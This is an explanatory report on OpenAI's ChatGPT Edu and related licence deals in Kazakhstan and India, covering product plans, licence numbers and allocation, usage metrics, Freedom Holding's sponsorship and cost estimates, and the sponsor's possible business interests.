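# OpenAI's agreements to supply ChatGPT to educators in Kazakhstan and India

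## What is ChatGPT Edu, and what did OpenAI announce in Kazakhstan and India?

ChatGPT Edu is a paid version of the chatbot ChatGPT for schools, universities and other educational institutions. The American company OpenAI launched it in 2024. In August 2025 OpenAI pledged about half a million ChatGPT licences to teachers and students in India. Each licence lets one named person use a paid version of ChatGPT for a set period. A large batch of the Indian licences was for ChatGPT Go, a cheaper consumer plan. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed with the government of Kazakhstan and a financial group, Freedom Holding Corp., to give 165,000 people in the Kazakh education system access to ChatGPT Edu.

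### Four versions of ChatGPT

The relevant plans are Free, ChatGPT Go, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT for Teachers. Free and Go are personal accounts, so users sign up and choose the settings without a school's involvement. Edu and Teachers run in workspaces, which are closed areas of ChatGPT where administrators decide who may join and what members may do. Most other differences between the plans follow from this difference in control.

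Free users can now hold unlimited everyday text chats, search the web, upload files and analyse data, though OpenAI puts separate caps on uploads and analysis, according to its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Web browsing and data analysis were both selling points in OpenAI's 2024 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Edu*. A teacher who only types questions and reads the answers would therefore notice two main changes on moving to Edu. The model would be better, since free users have GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenAI promises Edu users its latest flagship. Edu accounts also carry no advertisements, which may appear on Free and Go accounts, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

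ChatGPT Go is a low-priced monthly subscription for individual consumers. OpenAI introduced it in India at 399 rupees a month and has since extended it to every country where ChatGPT is available. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, subscribers get more file uploads, image generation and data analysis than on the Free plan, and the chatbot can use more of a long conversation as context. OpenAI may use subscribers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, and Go has no workspace where a college could manage its lecturers' subscriptions.

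An institution that wants ChatGPT Edu has to contact OpenAI, and the institution or a sponsor pays for its members. The institution's administrators run the workspace. They can let people log in with their existing school accounts, sync the membership list with the school's directory, and switch features on or off for particular groups. OpenAI also lists file uploads, data analysis and much higher message limits than on the Free plan among the features. A teacher can, for example, upload a spreadsheet of test marks and ask which questions most of the class got wrong. Since September 2026, members have also been able to share files and folders with chosen colleagues or the whole workspace. Edu shares most of its features with ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for businesses, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list several of the new features from autumn 2026, such as recurring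 tasks that a whole team can share, as available only on Enterprise.

A custom assistant, or "GPT", is a copy of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for one purpose by giving it standing instructions, reference files and a choice of tools. A chemistry teacher could load the syllabus into one, instruct it to answer pupils' questions with hints, and share it with the department. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, personal accounts can no longer create new GPTs, and in Edu workspaces creation depends on the product's availability and the workspace's settings. OpenAI plans to retire GPTs in favour of plugins, which bundle instructions and files with connections to other software. The retirement date for most Enterprise workspaces is 11 December 2026, but a school's date may differ because OpenAI has told Edu workspaces to go by the notices they receive.

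Some of the replacements are already available. In August 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to learn and teach with ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) introduced separate plugins for schoolteachers, college lecturers and college students. The schoolteachers' plugin helps to plan lessons and produce classroom materials, and the students' plugin includes a guided tutor and makes quizzes and flashcards from course notes. All three work in ChatGPT Edu and in ChatGPT for Teachers workspaces run by a school district.

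ChatGPT for Teachers is the plan most easily confused with Edu. It offers file uploads, data analysis and shared projects, and gives schools administrative tools much like Edu's, but only verified staff of American schools can use it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*, the plan is free through June 2028 and excludes students, whereas an institution can put both staff and students on Edu. OpenAI's arrangements in Kazakhstan and India are separate from ChatGPT for Teachers.

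### The two announcements

OpenAI made its India announcement first, launching the OpenAI Learning Accelerator, a programme of licences, training and research for Indian education, on 25 August 2025. OpenAI (2025) planned to distribute "approximately half a million ChatGPT licenses" to educators and students over the next six months through the education ministry, the regulator of technical colleges (AICTE) and a group of private schools (ARISE). It also put $500,000 into a research collaboration with IIT Madras, a leading engineering university, on how AI can improve learning. OpenAI did not say which plan the licences were for, and it is unclear how long they were to last. Rediff's *500K Free ChatGPT Licences for India* (2025) describes each licence as free "for six months", whereas OpenAI gave six months as the period for distributing them, though both may be true. That September, AICTE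 signed an agreement with OpenAI for 150,000 free ChatGPT Go licences lasting six months, according to Rising Kashmir's *AICTE signs MoU with OpenAI to advance AI in education* (2025).

Kazakhstan's government, OpenAI and Freedom Holding signed their agreement in Washington on 6 November 2025. Freedom Holding is a brokerage, banking and insurance group that is listed on Nasdaq and does most of its business in Kazakhstan. According to the press release, PR Newswire's *OpenAI and Freedom Holding Corp. to Advance Digital Education In Kazakhstan* (2025), Freedom pays, OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Edu with support in Kazakh and Russian, and the government coordinates the introduction. Teachers pay nothing and log in through BilimClass, a Kazakh online platform for schools. The release puts the number of educators at 165,000, from primary schools to universities. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan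 and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education* gives the figure as at least 165,000 licences a year for three years. The yearly licences probably renew access for roughly the same number of people rather than adding new teachers, so the agreement would cover fewer teachers than India's.

Under the Kazakh plan, an outside company would buy ChatGPT Edu for a stated number of people and years. The plan is set out in a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that usually binds its signatories less than a contract would. India's scheme began with OpenAI giving away access to ChatGPT.

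ChatGPT Edu reached India in large numbers only later, and in higher education. On 18 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced partnerships covering more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences, with institutions that include the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi. OpenAI did not say in that announcement who pays for them. Nearly seven months later, Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India and the Asia-Pacific region, gave the same figure of "more than 100,000" in *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). He also listed two institutions that were not in the February announcement, the Indian Institute of Management in Indore and DIT University. The repeated figure does not show whether the number of licences had grown.

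| | India: free licences | India: ChatGPT Edu | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 25 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 6 November 2025 |
| **Product** | "ChatGPT licenses", plan not named; ChatGPT Go for technical colleges | ChatGPT Edu | ChatGPT Edu |
| **Number** | About 500,000 | More than 100,000 | 165,000 (at least that many a year) |
| **Payer** | OpenAI | Not stated | Freedom Holding |
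| **Duration** | Six months each, according to Rediff; OpenAI gave only a six-month period for handing them out | Not stated | Three years |
| **Recipients** | Schoolteachers; staff and students of technical colleges | Universities and institutes | Educators and staff, from primary schools to universities |

The length of the licences may matter more than their number. If each Indian licence lasted six months and OpenAI kept to its timetable, the last of the half million expired around the end of August 2026. Under the terms of the memorandum, the Kazakh licences have about two years left.

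### Pledged, allocated, activated, used

All the numbers so far are for licences, and a licence passes through several stages before it affects a lesson. Someone pledges it in a speech or memorandum, and an administrator later allocates it to a named person. That person may then activate it by signing in and using it for the first time. Some of those who activate it go on to use it regularly.

OpenAI gives administrators of Edu workspaces a dashboard that counts in almost the same way. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* defines "seats enabled" as seats an administrator has assigned to users, excluding pending invitations, and "seats activated" as enabled users who have sent at least one message. Weekly active users sent at least one message in the last full week, Sunday to Saturday. A further count, seats purchased, comes after the pledge and before the allocation.

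Suppose a ministry announces ChatGPT Edu for 1,000 teachers. By the end of the first term, schools have sent in their staff lists and administrators have allocated 800 licences. The other 200 remain unallocated because some e-mail addresses are wrong and some teachers have changed jobs. Of the 800 teachers with licences, 500 sign in and send a message, and 150 do so in an ordinary week in March. An official could truthfully say that the programme provides for 1,000 teachers, that 800 have licences, or that 500 have used ChatGPT Edu. Weekly users are 30 per cent of those who have ever used it, 19 per cent of those with a licence and 15 per cent of the number announced.

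The gaps between the stages also have different causes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026), written for business customers, attributes a gap between purchased and enabled seats to account setup. If many people have access but few have started, OpenAI advises looking at training and building it around one real task. If people start but do not come back, it suggests looking for a "one-and-done" pattern. In the invented ministry, better staff lists would help 200 teachers, but the larger loss is the 350 who tried the tool and did not use it during that week in March.

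Even the last count, weekly active users, treats a teacher who asks one question a week the same as a colleague who prepares every lesson with ChatGPT. The dashboard covers only the workspace, so a teacher who has an Edu licence but keeps using an old personal account looks inactive. The total number of teachers who have ever started also tends to grow as a programme gets older, even if it becomes less popular, while weekly use can fall and presumably does in the school holidays.

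Official statements from Kazakhstan mostly concern the earlier stages, allocation and access. In June 2026 the science ministry said that 165,000 ChatGPT Edu licences had gone to educational institutions, teachers, students and researchers, according to Forbes.kz's *OpenAI запустила в Казахстане масштабный проект* (2026). At best, this figure counts allocated licences, since universities may hold some that they have not yet assigned to anyone. It also covers a wider group than in November 2025, when the recipients were educators and staff. On 19 November 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that teachers at Kazakh universities had gained access to ChatGPT Edu, according to *Токаев рассказал о партнерстве Казахстана с OpenAI...* by the Astana TV journalist Гринько (2026). His statement does not show how much teachers use it, if at all.

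Better usage figures for ChatGPT Edu need not be hard to get. Workspace administrators can see activated seats and weekly users on the dashboard, and OpenAI updates the data at least once a day. Use of the free Go licences in India is harder to track because they are individual subscriptions without a workspace. A college that wanted to know how many of its lecturers had ever opened ChatGPT would have to ask them or OpenAI.

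## What exactly was agreed in Kazakhstan, and who receives the licences?

Kazakhstan's arrangement with OpenAI developed from the promise of a pilot in September 2025 to a list of recipients in January 2026. It involves at least two documents: a memorandum of understanding that two Kazakh ministries signed with OpenAI and Freedom Holding in Washington, and a later "main agreement" between OpenAI, Freedom and Bilim Group, a Kazakh education technology company. Neither text appears to be public, so the terms are known only from the parties' announcements. These all give a figure of 165,000 licences but differ on who signed, how long the licences last and who gets them.

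### The September pilot

On 22 September 2025, President Tokayev met executives from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other American companies in New York. OpenAI announced there that it would pilot a new generation of ChatGPT for teachers and students in Kazakhstan, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan to Strengthen Innovation Ties with Amazon, Meta and OpenAI*. Kevin Mills, who runs OpenAI's education and government programmes, told a roundtable chaired by Tokayev that the company was developing two versions. One would help teachers gather material, build courses and check assignments. The other would be a personal mentor for students, like Jarvis, the computer assistant in *Iron Man*, according to MadeniPortal.kz's *OpenAI Chooses Kazakhstan as the First Country to Launch AI Tools*. Neither report gives the number of users or identifies who would pay.

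The November plan instead offered educators ChatGPT Edu, an existing product, and no longer included the mentor for students. The separate plugins for teachers and college students that OpenAI released in August 2026 seem closer to what Mills had described, but they are not specific to Kazakhstan. The claim to be first also became more modest. In September, Kazakhstan was to be the first country in the world to host such a pilot. By November, Freedom was calling it "one of the first in the world" to introduce ChatGPT Edu nationally, in the release carried by PR Newswire, and in January the science ministry claimed only a first for Central Asia.

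It is hard to tell when the pilot started, or whether there was only one. Two days after the New York meetings, El.kz's *OpenAI launches unique ChatGPT for Kazakhstan* (2025) reported that leading universities were already introducing ChatGPT and that teachers were getting workshops on how to use it. The article does not name the universities or the version of ChatGPT. Later that year, Tokayev told an education forum that his September agreements with OpenAI had led to a pilot, which Kazakhstan had launched, according to Kupbayeva's *Tokayev announces pilot project with ChatGPT for education in Kazakhstan*. Yet Sayasat Nurbek, the minister of science and higher education, still said the pilot would take place the following year when he spoke at Maqsut Narikbayev University in Astana. He expected it to reach 40,000 educators and several thousand students in universities and colleges, according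 to the university's report, published on 28 November (MNU, 2025).

These statements could all be true if "pilot" meant different things. Some universities may have been trying out ordinary ChatGPT accounts in September, while Nurbek was talking about the first batch of ChatGPT Edu licences. His figure of 40,000 is close to the country's roughly 38,000 university teachers, so he may have meant mainly his own ministry's staff. In March 2026 the Ministry of Education, which is responsible for schools, was preparing to launch another "pilot", with 100,000 licences.

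### Who signed in Washington

The signing on 6 November 2025 took place around the C5+1 Business Forum, a meeting between the five Central Asian states and the United States. Accounts differ on who signed the document and what they call it.

| Account | Kazakh state | Companies | Name of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire, 7 November 2025 | "Government of the Republic of Kazakhstan" | OpenAI, Freedom | Strategic agreement |
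| Government of Kazakhstan, November 2025 | AI ministry, science ministry | OpenAI, Freedom, Kazakhtelecom | Memorandum of understanding |
| MNU, 28 November 2025 | AI ministry, science ministry | OpenAI, Freedom | Memorandum of understanding |
| Freedom Holding Corp. (2026), 6 August 2026 | AI ministry, science ministry | OpenAI, Freedom | Memorandum of understanding |

"Strategic agreement" and "memorandum" almost certainly refer to the same document. Freedom used the term "strategic agreement" in its release the day after the signing, but in August 2026 the company described what it had signed in Washington as a memorandum of understanding. If they are the same document, "government" in the release would be shorthand for the two ministries.

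The main discrepancy between the accounts is whether Kazakhtelecom, the national telecommunications operator, signed the memorandum. The government listed it as a signatory, and a second official text, *Kazakhstan and OpenAI Signed a Memorandum to Develop Education through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has the same five names. The ministries were present at the signing, so their list is probably right and the shorter lists, which omit Kazakhtelecom, are probably incomplete. The difference matters little in practice, because Kazakhtelecom has no task in any of the accounts and is not a party to the later main agreement.

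The Ministry of Education is on none of the lists, although most of the licences were to go to teachers in its sector. In the university's account, the memorandum covers higher, technical and vocational education, with no mention of schools. But schools were part of the plan, since Freedom's release covered primary and secondary teachers, and Mills spoke in both official texts of bringing the benefits of AI into schools. The ministry seems to have joined the arrangement later. In February 2026 Freedom's chief executive, Timur Turlov, said the company had agreed the division of licences with the ministries of science, education and digital development, according to *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan* (2026).

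### The main agreement and what each party undertook

On 21 January 2026 the science ministry announced that Kazakhstan had joined the first group of countries in Education for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments. The other members were Estonia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Greece, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*. Joining did not add to the 165,000 licences, but the announcement revealed the main agreement. The official account, *Kazakhstan Becomes First in Central Asia to Implement ChatGPT Edu in Education* (2026), calls it the "master agreement" and names OpenAI, Freedom Holding and Bilim Group as its parties. The announcements give no date for it, but the ministry presented it as one of the steps that followed the memorandum, which would put it between early November and late January.

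The Kazakh government is not one of the three parties to the contract. If the announcements are complete, the ministries have only a memorandum stating intentions. A teacher or ministry that did not receive the promised licences might therefore have little to enforce, though the memorandum could contain unpublished binding clauses. The contract's name, translated as "master agreement", is weak evidence of how it works, since Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park, used "main agreement" in its English version. A master agreement usually sets general conditions and leaves quantities and prices to later orders, so the three-year promise could depend on an order each year.

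The division of work is clearer than the legal form:

- **Freedom Holding** pays. The project uses no state budget money and no outside grants, according to the science ministry.
- **OpenAI** supplies ChatGPT Edu, and its specialists were to help run regular training sessions from January 2026.
- **The government** coordinates the introduction and is to fit ChatGPT Edu into national education standards and teachers' professional training.
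- **Bilim Group** connects OpenAI's technology to the education system. It also helps to write guidance on using AI in schools, colleges and universities, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 30 countries with a high level of AI*.

Freedom said in its November release that all educators would access ChatGPT Edu through BilimClass, Bilim Group's school platform, though no one had yet named Bilim Group as a party. Bilim Group has more than 15 digital education products, with a combined audience that Freedom puts at about a million users a day, so the choice gave OpenAI a route into schools that already had logins and staff records. In August 2026 Freedom became a principal participant in Bilim Group, so the payer now has a stake in the company doing the integration.

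The ministries also agreed that teachers may use ChatGPT Edu to draft assessment criteria and feedback on pupils' work but must make all decisions on grades themselves, according to Astana Hub. Mills, however, had spoken in September of an assistant that could check assignments, and Turlov said in February that teachers would use it to "create and grade tests". Both accounts could be true if the chatbot marks a test and the teacher decides whether to accept the marks, but the announcements do not specify how closely the teacher must check them.

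The parties also promised specific features, which can change during the three-year plan. Freedom's November release, carried by PR Newswire, lists several that teachers would get and free users would not, including unlimited uploads, connections to learning management systems, and custom GPTs set up for a subject or a set of marking criteria. OpenAI is already replacing custom GPTs. Kazakh teachers may well end up with something better, but the promise covers whatever OpenAI is selling as "ChatGPT Edu" at any point in the three years.

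### How long the licences last

The government's November statement gave a three-year term, and the second official text repeated it. Neither Freedom's release nor the January announcements gave a duration, though the January announcements included the total and its division between sectors.

The same people probably renew their licences each year. In January the ministries divided a single total of 165,000 among the sectors, and they have not announced a timetable for moving licences to other teachers. It would also be odd to give a teacher a licence for only one year if she is supposed to build ChatGPT into her lessons. If the licences did go to new people each year, 495,000 people would receive one, enough for more than four-fifths of the country's nearly 600,000 teachers.

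Turlov said in February that 165,000 licences "have been financed", but he did not say for how long. Freedom might have paid for the first year or committed to funding all three.

The start date of the three-year term is also unclear. If the term began at the signing in Washington in November 2025, it ends in November 2028. Schools did not have the licences at that point, and El.kz's *ChatGPT Edu in Kazakhstan* (2026) reported on 11 March that the Ministry of Education was still preparing the official launch. On that count, schoolteachers had lost four months of their first year by then. If the term starts when an institution receives its licences, schools could have access into 2029.

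Some parts of the arrangement are therefore much firmer than others. Accounts from more than one participant support the existence of the memorandum, the three parties to the main agreement and the first 165,000 licences. Only the government's description of the memorandum supports the second and third years, and the memorandum probably does not bind anyone to deliver them. The training and the research on results are also plans. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Moves Early on AI in Education Through OpenAI Partnership*, Valerie Focke, who leads OpenAI's education work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, described a phased rollout that begins with educators and includes measuring the effects on learning, but she gave no dates for the later phases.

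### Who gets the 165,000 licences

The January announcement divided the licences among three groups. Teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges get 100,000, or 61 per cent. Teachers and administrators in universities get 62,800, or 38 per cent. Members of Astana Hub get the remaining 2,200. Turlov gave nearly the same breakdown a month later, in rounded numbers.

The blocks look very different next to the number of people who work in each sector.

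| Sector | Licences | Teachers in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Preschools, schools and vocational colleges | 100,000 | About 541,000 |
| Universities, including administrators | 62,800 | 38,014 |
| Astana Hub | 2,200 | Not a teaching body |

The 541,000 is the sum of three Education Ministry figures in Adyrna's *Today is Teachers' Day*: 399,247 schoolteachers, 100,566 preschool teachers and 41,155 vocational college teachers. Other official counts are close. The government reported 406,000 schoolteachers for the 2024–25 school year, according to primeminister.kz's *Reforms in Education*. For the following year, the statistics office counted 38,684 vocational teachers and another 5,170 industrial training staff in *Technical and vocational, post-secondary education in the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025).

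The 100,000 licences are enough for fewer than one in five of the roughly 541,000 teachers outside universities. Even if preschools and colleges received none, the licences would cover only about a quarter of the 406,000 schoolteachers. The actual share is lower because, according to El.kz, the Ministry of Education distributed the licences among preschools, schools and colleges, with schools receiving the most. If the ministry divided them in proportion to staff, schools would have about 74,000, enough for 18 per cent of their teachers, or nine in a school with 50. The announcements do not explain how head teachers should choose who gets a licence.

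Universities, by contrast, have more licences than teachers. They employed 38,014 teachers at the start of the 2025–26 academic year, according to the statistics office's *Higher education in the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). With 62,800 licences, they could give one to every teacher and still have nearly 25,000 for administrators. A university lecturer who wants ChatGPT Edu can probably get it, whereas most schoolteachers cannot. The imbalance may be related to who attended the signing in Washington, where the science ministry, which is responsible for universities, was represented and the Ministry of Education apparently was not. It may also be deliberate, since universities are fewer (116, against about 8,000 schools) and easier to connect.

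The large block of university licences might explain why the science ministry counted students and researchers among the recipients in June 2026, as Forbes.kz reported. Universities with more licences than their staff wanted could have passed some on, and MNU had expected its students to have access from the start. But students cannot have received many, because Kazakhstan has 678,100 of them in higher education. Even if administrators gave up all their licences, these would cover fewer than 4 per cent of students.

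The 2,200 licences for Astana Hub go to its "ecosystem", which normally means the start-ups and other companies around the technology park. Valeriya Tyo, the park's managing director, linked the licences to students at Tomorrow School, where participants teach one another, and in the training programme Tech Orda. Either way, few recipients are likely to be teachers.

"165,000 teachers" therefore cannot be literally true. Even if all 100,000 licences in the largest block go to working teachers and every university teacher also takes one, that makes only about 138,000 teachers. The other 27,000 licences, roughly one in six, must go to administrators, students, researchers and members of Astana Hub, or stay unused. DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan rolls out AI in schools* nevertheless has "165,000 teachers" in its headline and "165,000 educators" in its text. In the second official account of the memorandum,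 all the licences also go to teachers, while the government's other version has "educators and staff". In August 2026 Freedom wrote that more than 160,000 teachers had gained access, which fits the total without Astana Hub (162,800), but only if university administrators count as teachers.

Turlov's promise that "each teacher will receive a smart assistant" and the line in Freedom's release about all educators in Kazakhstan are further from the licence numbers. The Ministry of Education planned another 100,000 licences for the second half of 2026, which would bring the total for preschools, schools and colleges to 200,000. Even then, only 37 per cent of their teachers would be covered.

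## Who pays for Kazakhstan's licences, and what does the payer gain?

Freedom Holding pays for Kazakhstan's ChatGPT Edu licences but did not give a price in its announcements of the agreement. A rough estimate is $9 million a year, though the true figure could be less than half of that or several times as much. Freedom can afford it, with yearly revenue of more than $2 billion. The company also has a lot of business that depends on the Kazakh state. This includes a planned computing centre costing about $2 billion, which it announced alongside the ChatGPT agreement. The same ministry signed the memoranda for both projects, though the announcements do not make one a condition of the other.

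### Freedom Holding and Timur Turlov

Timur Turlov founded the brokerage Freedom Finance in Kazakhstan in 2011. From 2015 he merged his companies into an American-registered energy company, which became Freedom Holding Corp. and joined Nasdaq in 2019. He is its chief executive and chairman and owns about 69 per cent of the shares, according to Freedom Holding's *Annual Report 2026* (2026). That stake lets him control who sits on the board, and a decision to fund a national education project is largely his.

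Brokerage is still the group's largest source of revenue, at 38 per cent, followed by banking and insurance. The group also delivers groceries, sells travel and concert tickets, and is building a telecommunications business. About 84 per cent of its revenue comes from subsidiaries in Kazakhstan.

Freedom Holding (2026) reported revenue of $2.19 billion and net income of $153.3 million for the year to March 2026, twice the previous year's profit. The number of bank customers also doubled, to about 5 million. In the three months to June 2026, revenue rose by 40 per cent from a year earlier, but net income fell from $37.4 million to $31.7 million, according to Politis' *Freedom Holding Reports 40% Revenue Growth in Q1 FY2027* (2026).

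### What the licences may cost

Turlov and the science ministry say that the project uses no government funding. The money comes from Freedom, a listed company. Shareholders other than Turlov own about 31 per cent of the company, so they bear part of the cost.

The annual report does not identify a sum for the licences under social projects, sponsorship or spending commitments, the obvious places to look. The social projects include chess, football, scholarships and a theatre renovation, but not ChatGPT. Advertising and sponsorship came to $103.3 million, with no separate item for OpenAI. The capital commitments, up to $84.1 million, are for telecommunications equipment and software.

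Ordinary reasons could keep the licences from appearing there. A few million dollars would be well under 1 per cent of the group's expenses. Freedom could also record the payment as software or charity, both of which it counts as general and administrative expense. Its financial year ended on 31 March 2026, when schools were only just preparing for the launch, so much of the first year's cost may belong in the next accounts.

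The cost can still be estimated from a monthly price. Each dollar of that price adds $1.98 million a year (165,000 licences × $1 × 12 months). The table applies this to four prices. The $4.50 price is roughly what ChatGPT Go cost at launch in India, converted at about 88 rupees to the dollar. The other three are round numbers chosen to show the range.

| Monthly price per licence | Cost for one year | Cost for three years | One year as a share of Freedom's $61.1 million foundation spending |
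|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4.0 million | $11.9 million | 6% |
| $4.50 | $8.9 million | $26.7 million | 15% |
| $10 | $19.8 million | $59.4 million | 32% |
| $20 | $39.6 million | $118.8 million | 65% |

These figures assume that Freedom pays the same price for every licence, for all 12 months, whether or not anyone uses it. They exclude the cost of training and of connecting ChatGPT Edu to school systems. The Go price is only a rough guide. Edu is a better product, so it should cost more, but a customer buying 165,000 licences can expect a large discount. OpenAI may also have accepted a low price to win a national customer. On balance, the lower half of the table seems more likely than the upper half.

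The last column compares the licences with Freedom's main channel for giving. In the year to March 2026 the company put $61.1 million through its non-profit foundation, Freedom Shapagat, according to Freedom Holding (2026). At the Go price, ChatGPT Edu would cost about as much as either of two sports organisations that Freedom sponsors:

| Recipient or project | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Youth Football League | $10.7 million | Year to March 2026 |
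| Kazakhstan Chess Federation | $10.0 million | Year to March 2026 |
| AI centre at SDU University | $2.72 million | Not stated |
| Sports facilities | $41 million | Until 2029 |

The first two amounts come from the annual report and may overlap with the foundation's $61.1 million. The other two come from *Сколько Тимур Турлов вкладывает в развитие технологий в Казахстане* (Сорокина, 2026), a favourable profile of Turlov's investments.

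Turlov's private holding company owns the football league, and he has a management position at the chess federation. Freedom discloses its dealings with both as related-party transactions, meaning transactions with people or organisations close to its management. Companies controlled by that management received $27.2 million, or 26 per cent, of Freedom's advertising and sponsorship spending that year. The ChatGPT licences look different because the money presumably goes to OpenAI, an outside supplier.

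### The NVIDIA computing centre

Freedom announced a second agreement in Washington in November 2025, for a large AI data centre in Kazakhstan. The plan was for a 100-megawatt centre with $2 billion worth of chips from the American company NVIDIA, according to Oninvest's *Freedom Holding signed agreements with OpenAI and Nvidia*. Freedom calls the centre a "sovereign" AI hub, which generally means that a country's companies and public bodies can run AI on computers inside its borders.

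The signed document is a non-binding memorandum between Freedom, NVIDIA and Kazakhstan's Ministry of AI and Digital Development. In its annual report, Freedom Holding describes the $2 billion as a preliminary internal estimate of the initial investment. That is more than the company's shareholders' equity of $1.49 billion and about 13 times its net income for the year. It therefore plans to borrow much of the money or raise it from outside investors, and warns that it may delay, shrink or abandon the project if it cannot secure that funding. It may also need an American export licence for the most advanced chips.

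In February 2026, Turlov said that the design, feasibility study and financial model were still in progress, according to *Timur Turlov explained how OpenAI licenses will be distributed for Kazakhstan*. One possible site was Data Center Valley, a special zone in the northern city of Ekibastuz. The site is still undecided in the annual report, which covers the period to March.

By October the plans had become somewhat more concrete. Freedom Holding (2026) said that it would open a first public GPU cloud in 2027 while it developed the $2 billion hub. A GPU cloud rents out the chips that train and run AI models. Turlov said that demand was already twice the capacity of the hub's first stage (Stan, 2026, *Freedom Holding plans a $2bn Kazakhstan AI hub*). He had also met NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before. The demand is encouraging for Freedom, but its value depends on how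 many interested customers have signed contracts.

Freedom hopes to earn far more from telecommunications and data centres than it could from a school project. Turlov told investors that the business could bring in several billion dollars of revenue in the coming years and become the group's fourth main source of income, according to vg-news.ru's *Авторитет Казахстана растет*, which is promotional in tone. He also said that Freedom had signed contracts worth tens of millions of dollars in the new facilities' first year. Those contracts are so much smaller that there is reason to treat the multibillion-dollar figure as an ambition.

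### What Freedom may gain

The most straightforward gain is reputation. Freedom defines sponsorship in its accounts as support given "in exchange for brand visibility", and a sponsorship in schools reaches more households than most. Its bank competes with larger rivals such as Halyk and Kaspi for retail customers. It sells payroll accounts to employers, including in education, and a payment card for children aged 5 to 18. Freedom also works with educational platforms to give children cashback for good grades. Teachers and parents are therefore potential customers, although the announcements do not connect ChatGPT Edu accounts with any of the bank's products.

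Freedom's shares rose by about 1 per cent on 7 November 2025 while the S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent, and Oninvest attributed the rise to the two agreements. Even if that is right, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT. A $2 billion data centre would matter far more to most shareholders than a few million dollars of school software.

Freedom also has a direct business interest in education technology because it owns a stake in Bilim Group, which runs BilimClass. *Тимур Турлов*, an October 2026 article in Ак Жайык, describes education technology as a way to expand Freedom's business. It says Bilim Group's services cover 70 per cent of "educational processes", but does not make clear how this was measured. If ChatGPT Edu makes BilimClass more useful to schools, part of Freedom's spending on licences will raise the value of its stake.

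Freedom's philanthropy and business overlap in chess as well as education. It funds chess in Kazakhstan, including a conference on chess in education, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy ChessBase, a chess software company. This does not show that Freedom made the gifts to prepare for the purchases. Turlov may simply like chess and education, and so both donate to them and invest in them.

Its ties with the state are the most valuable and the hardest to assess. The annual report documents several of them:

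- **Mortgages.** Freedom's bank had $581 million of digital mortgages under state support programmes in March 2026. Under the government's programme, the state provides the funding and buys the mortgages from the bank, which remains liable if borrowers default.
- **Cheap loans.** Two state development bodies, the Agrarian Credit Corporation and the Damu fund, had lent the bank about $83 million at interest rates of 1.5 to 3.5 per cent. The bank has to lend this money on to farms and small businesses.
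- **Licences and regulation.** Freedom needs state licences for banking, insurance and telecommunications, and may need radio frequencies for its new network.
- **Public customers.** Its cloud business sells to government bodies. In September 2026 it signed a memorandum to build a data centre for the Institute of Nuclear Physics, according to CNews' *Freedom Cloud Тимура Турлова построит дата-центр для Института ядерной физики* (2026).

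Ordinary regulation can cost Freedom far more than the licences do. In the year to March 2026 its written insurance premiums fell by $157 million, mainly because of a new cap on the commissions that insurers pay for policies sold with loans. That drop is larger than the cost of three years of ChatGPT Edu at any price in the table above. The cap suggests that Freedom's good works do not protect it from unwelcome rules, though it came before the ChatGPT agreement.

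Freedom's planned data centre is the possible conflict of interest most closely linked to the education project. The AI ministry signed both the OpenAI memorandum, under which Freedom pays for the licences, and the NVIDIA memorandum, under which Freedom hopes to build the data centre. Freedom Holding does not expect direct state funding for the centre, but it mentions possible tax incentives and infrastructure support, and the centre needs a reliable supply of electricity. An official grateful for 165,000 licences might be more willing to help with these needs. That is an inference, and the documents do not show that it happened. It is also possible that the ministry chose Freedom for both projects because few other Kazakh companies had the money and the American contacts.

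Freedom may also gain some standing with the American government, whose permission it will probably need to import NVIDIA's best chips. Paying for an American company's product in Kazakh schools may help Freedom look like a good partner. This is more speculative than the link with the Kazakh ministry.

### For and against a private sponsor

The best argument for Freedom's sponsorship is that teachers got the licences without the state paying for them. A ministry with many other demands on its school budget would have had trouble justifying millions of dollars for a product whose effects on Kazakh pupils nobody had measured. If teachers do not use ChatGPT Edu, Freedom's shareholders bear the financial loss, and the ministries lose mainly the time they spent on training and administration.

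Freedom's self-interest does not make the licences less useful to teachers. It may even help, because the failure of a national project it has publicly backed would embarrass the company. Freedom was also supporting education before the OpenAI agreement. It supports Teach for Qazaqstan, which trains teachers, and since 2024 it has paid for students to attend regional universities.

The main objection to the gift is that it makes it harder to judge what Kazakhstan is getting. When a ministry buys software, it has to defend the price and can compare several products. Here the sponsor provided the money for OpenAI's product, so the ministries had much less reason to ask whether a cheaper or better assistant existed. Without the texts of the agreements, the public also cannot check whether Freedom received anything in return. Publishing them, with the price, would answer much of this objection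 and would be easy unless OpenAI insists on keeping its discounts secret.

Sponsorship can also end. Freedom's sponsorship spending through Shapagat fell by $4.8 million in the year to March 2026, when earlier commitments to several sports and educational organisations did not recur. The ChatGPT project has a nominal three-year term, but it depends on a company with one controlling shareholder and several expensive plans.

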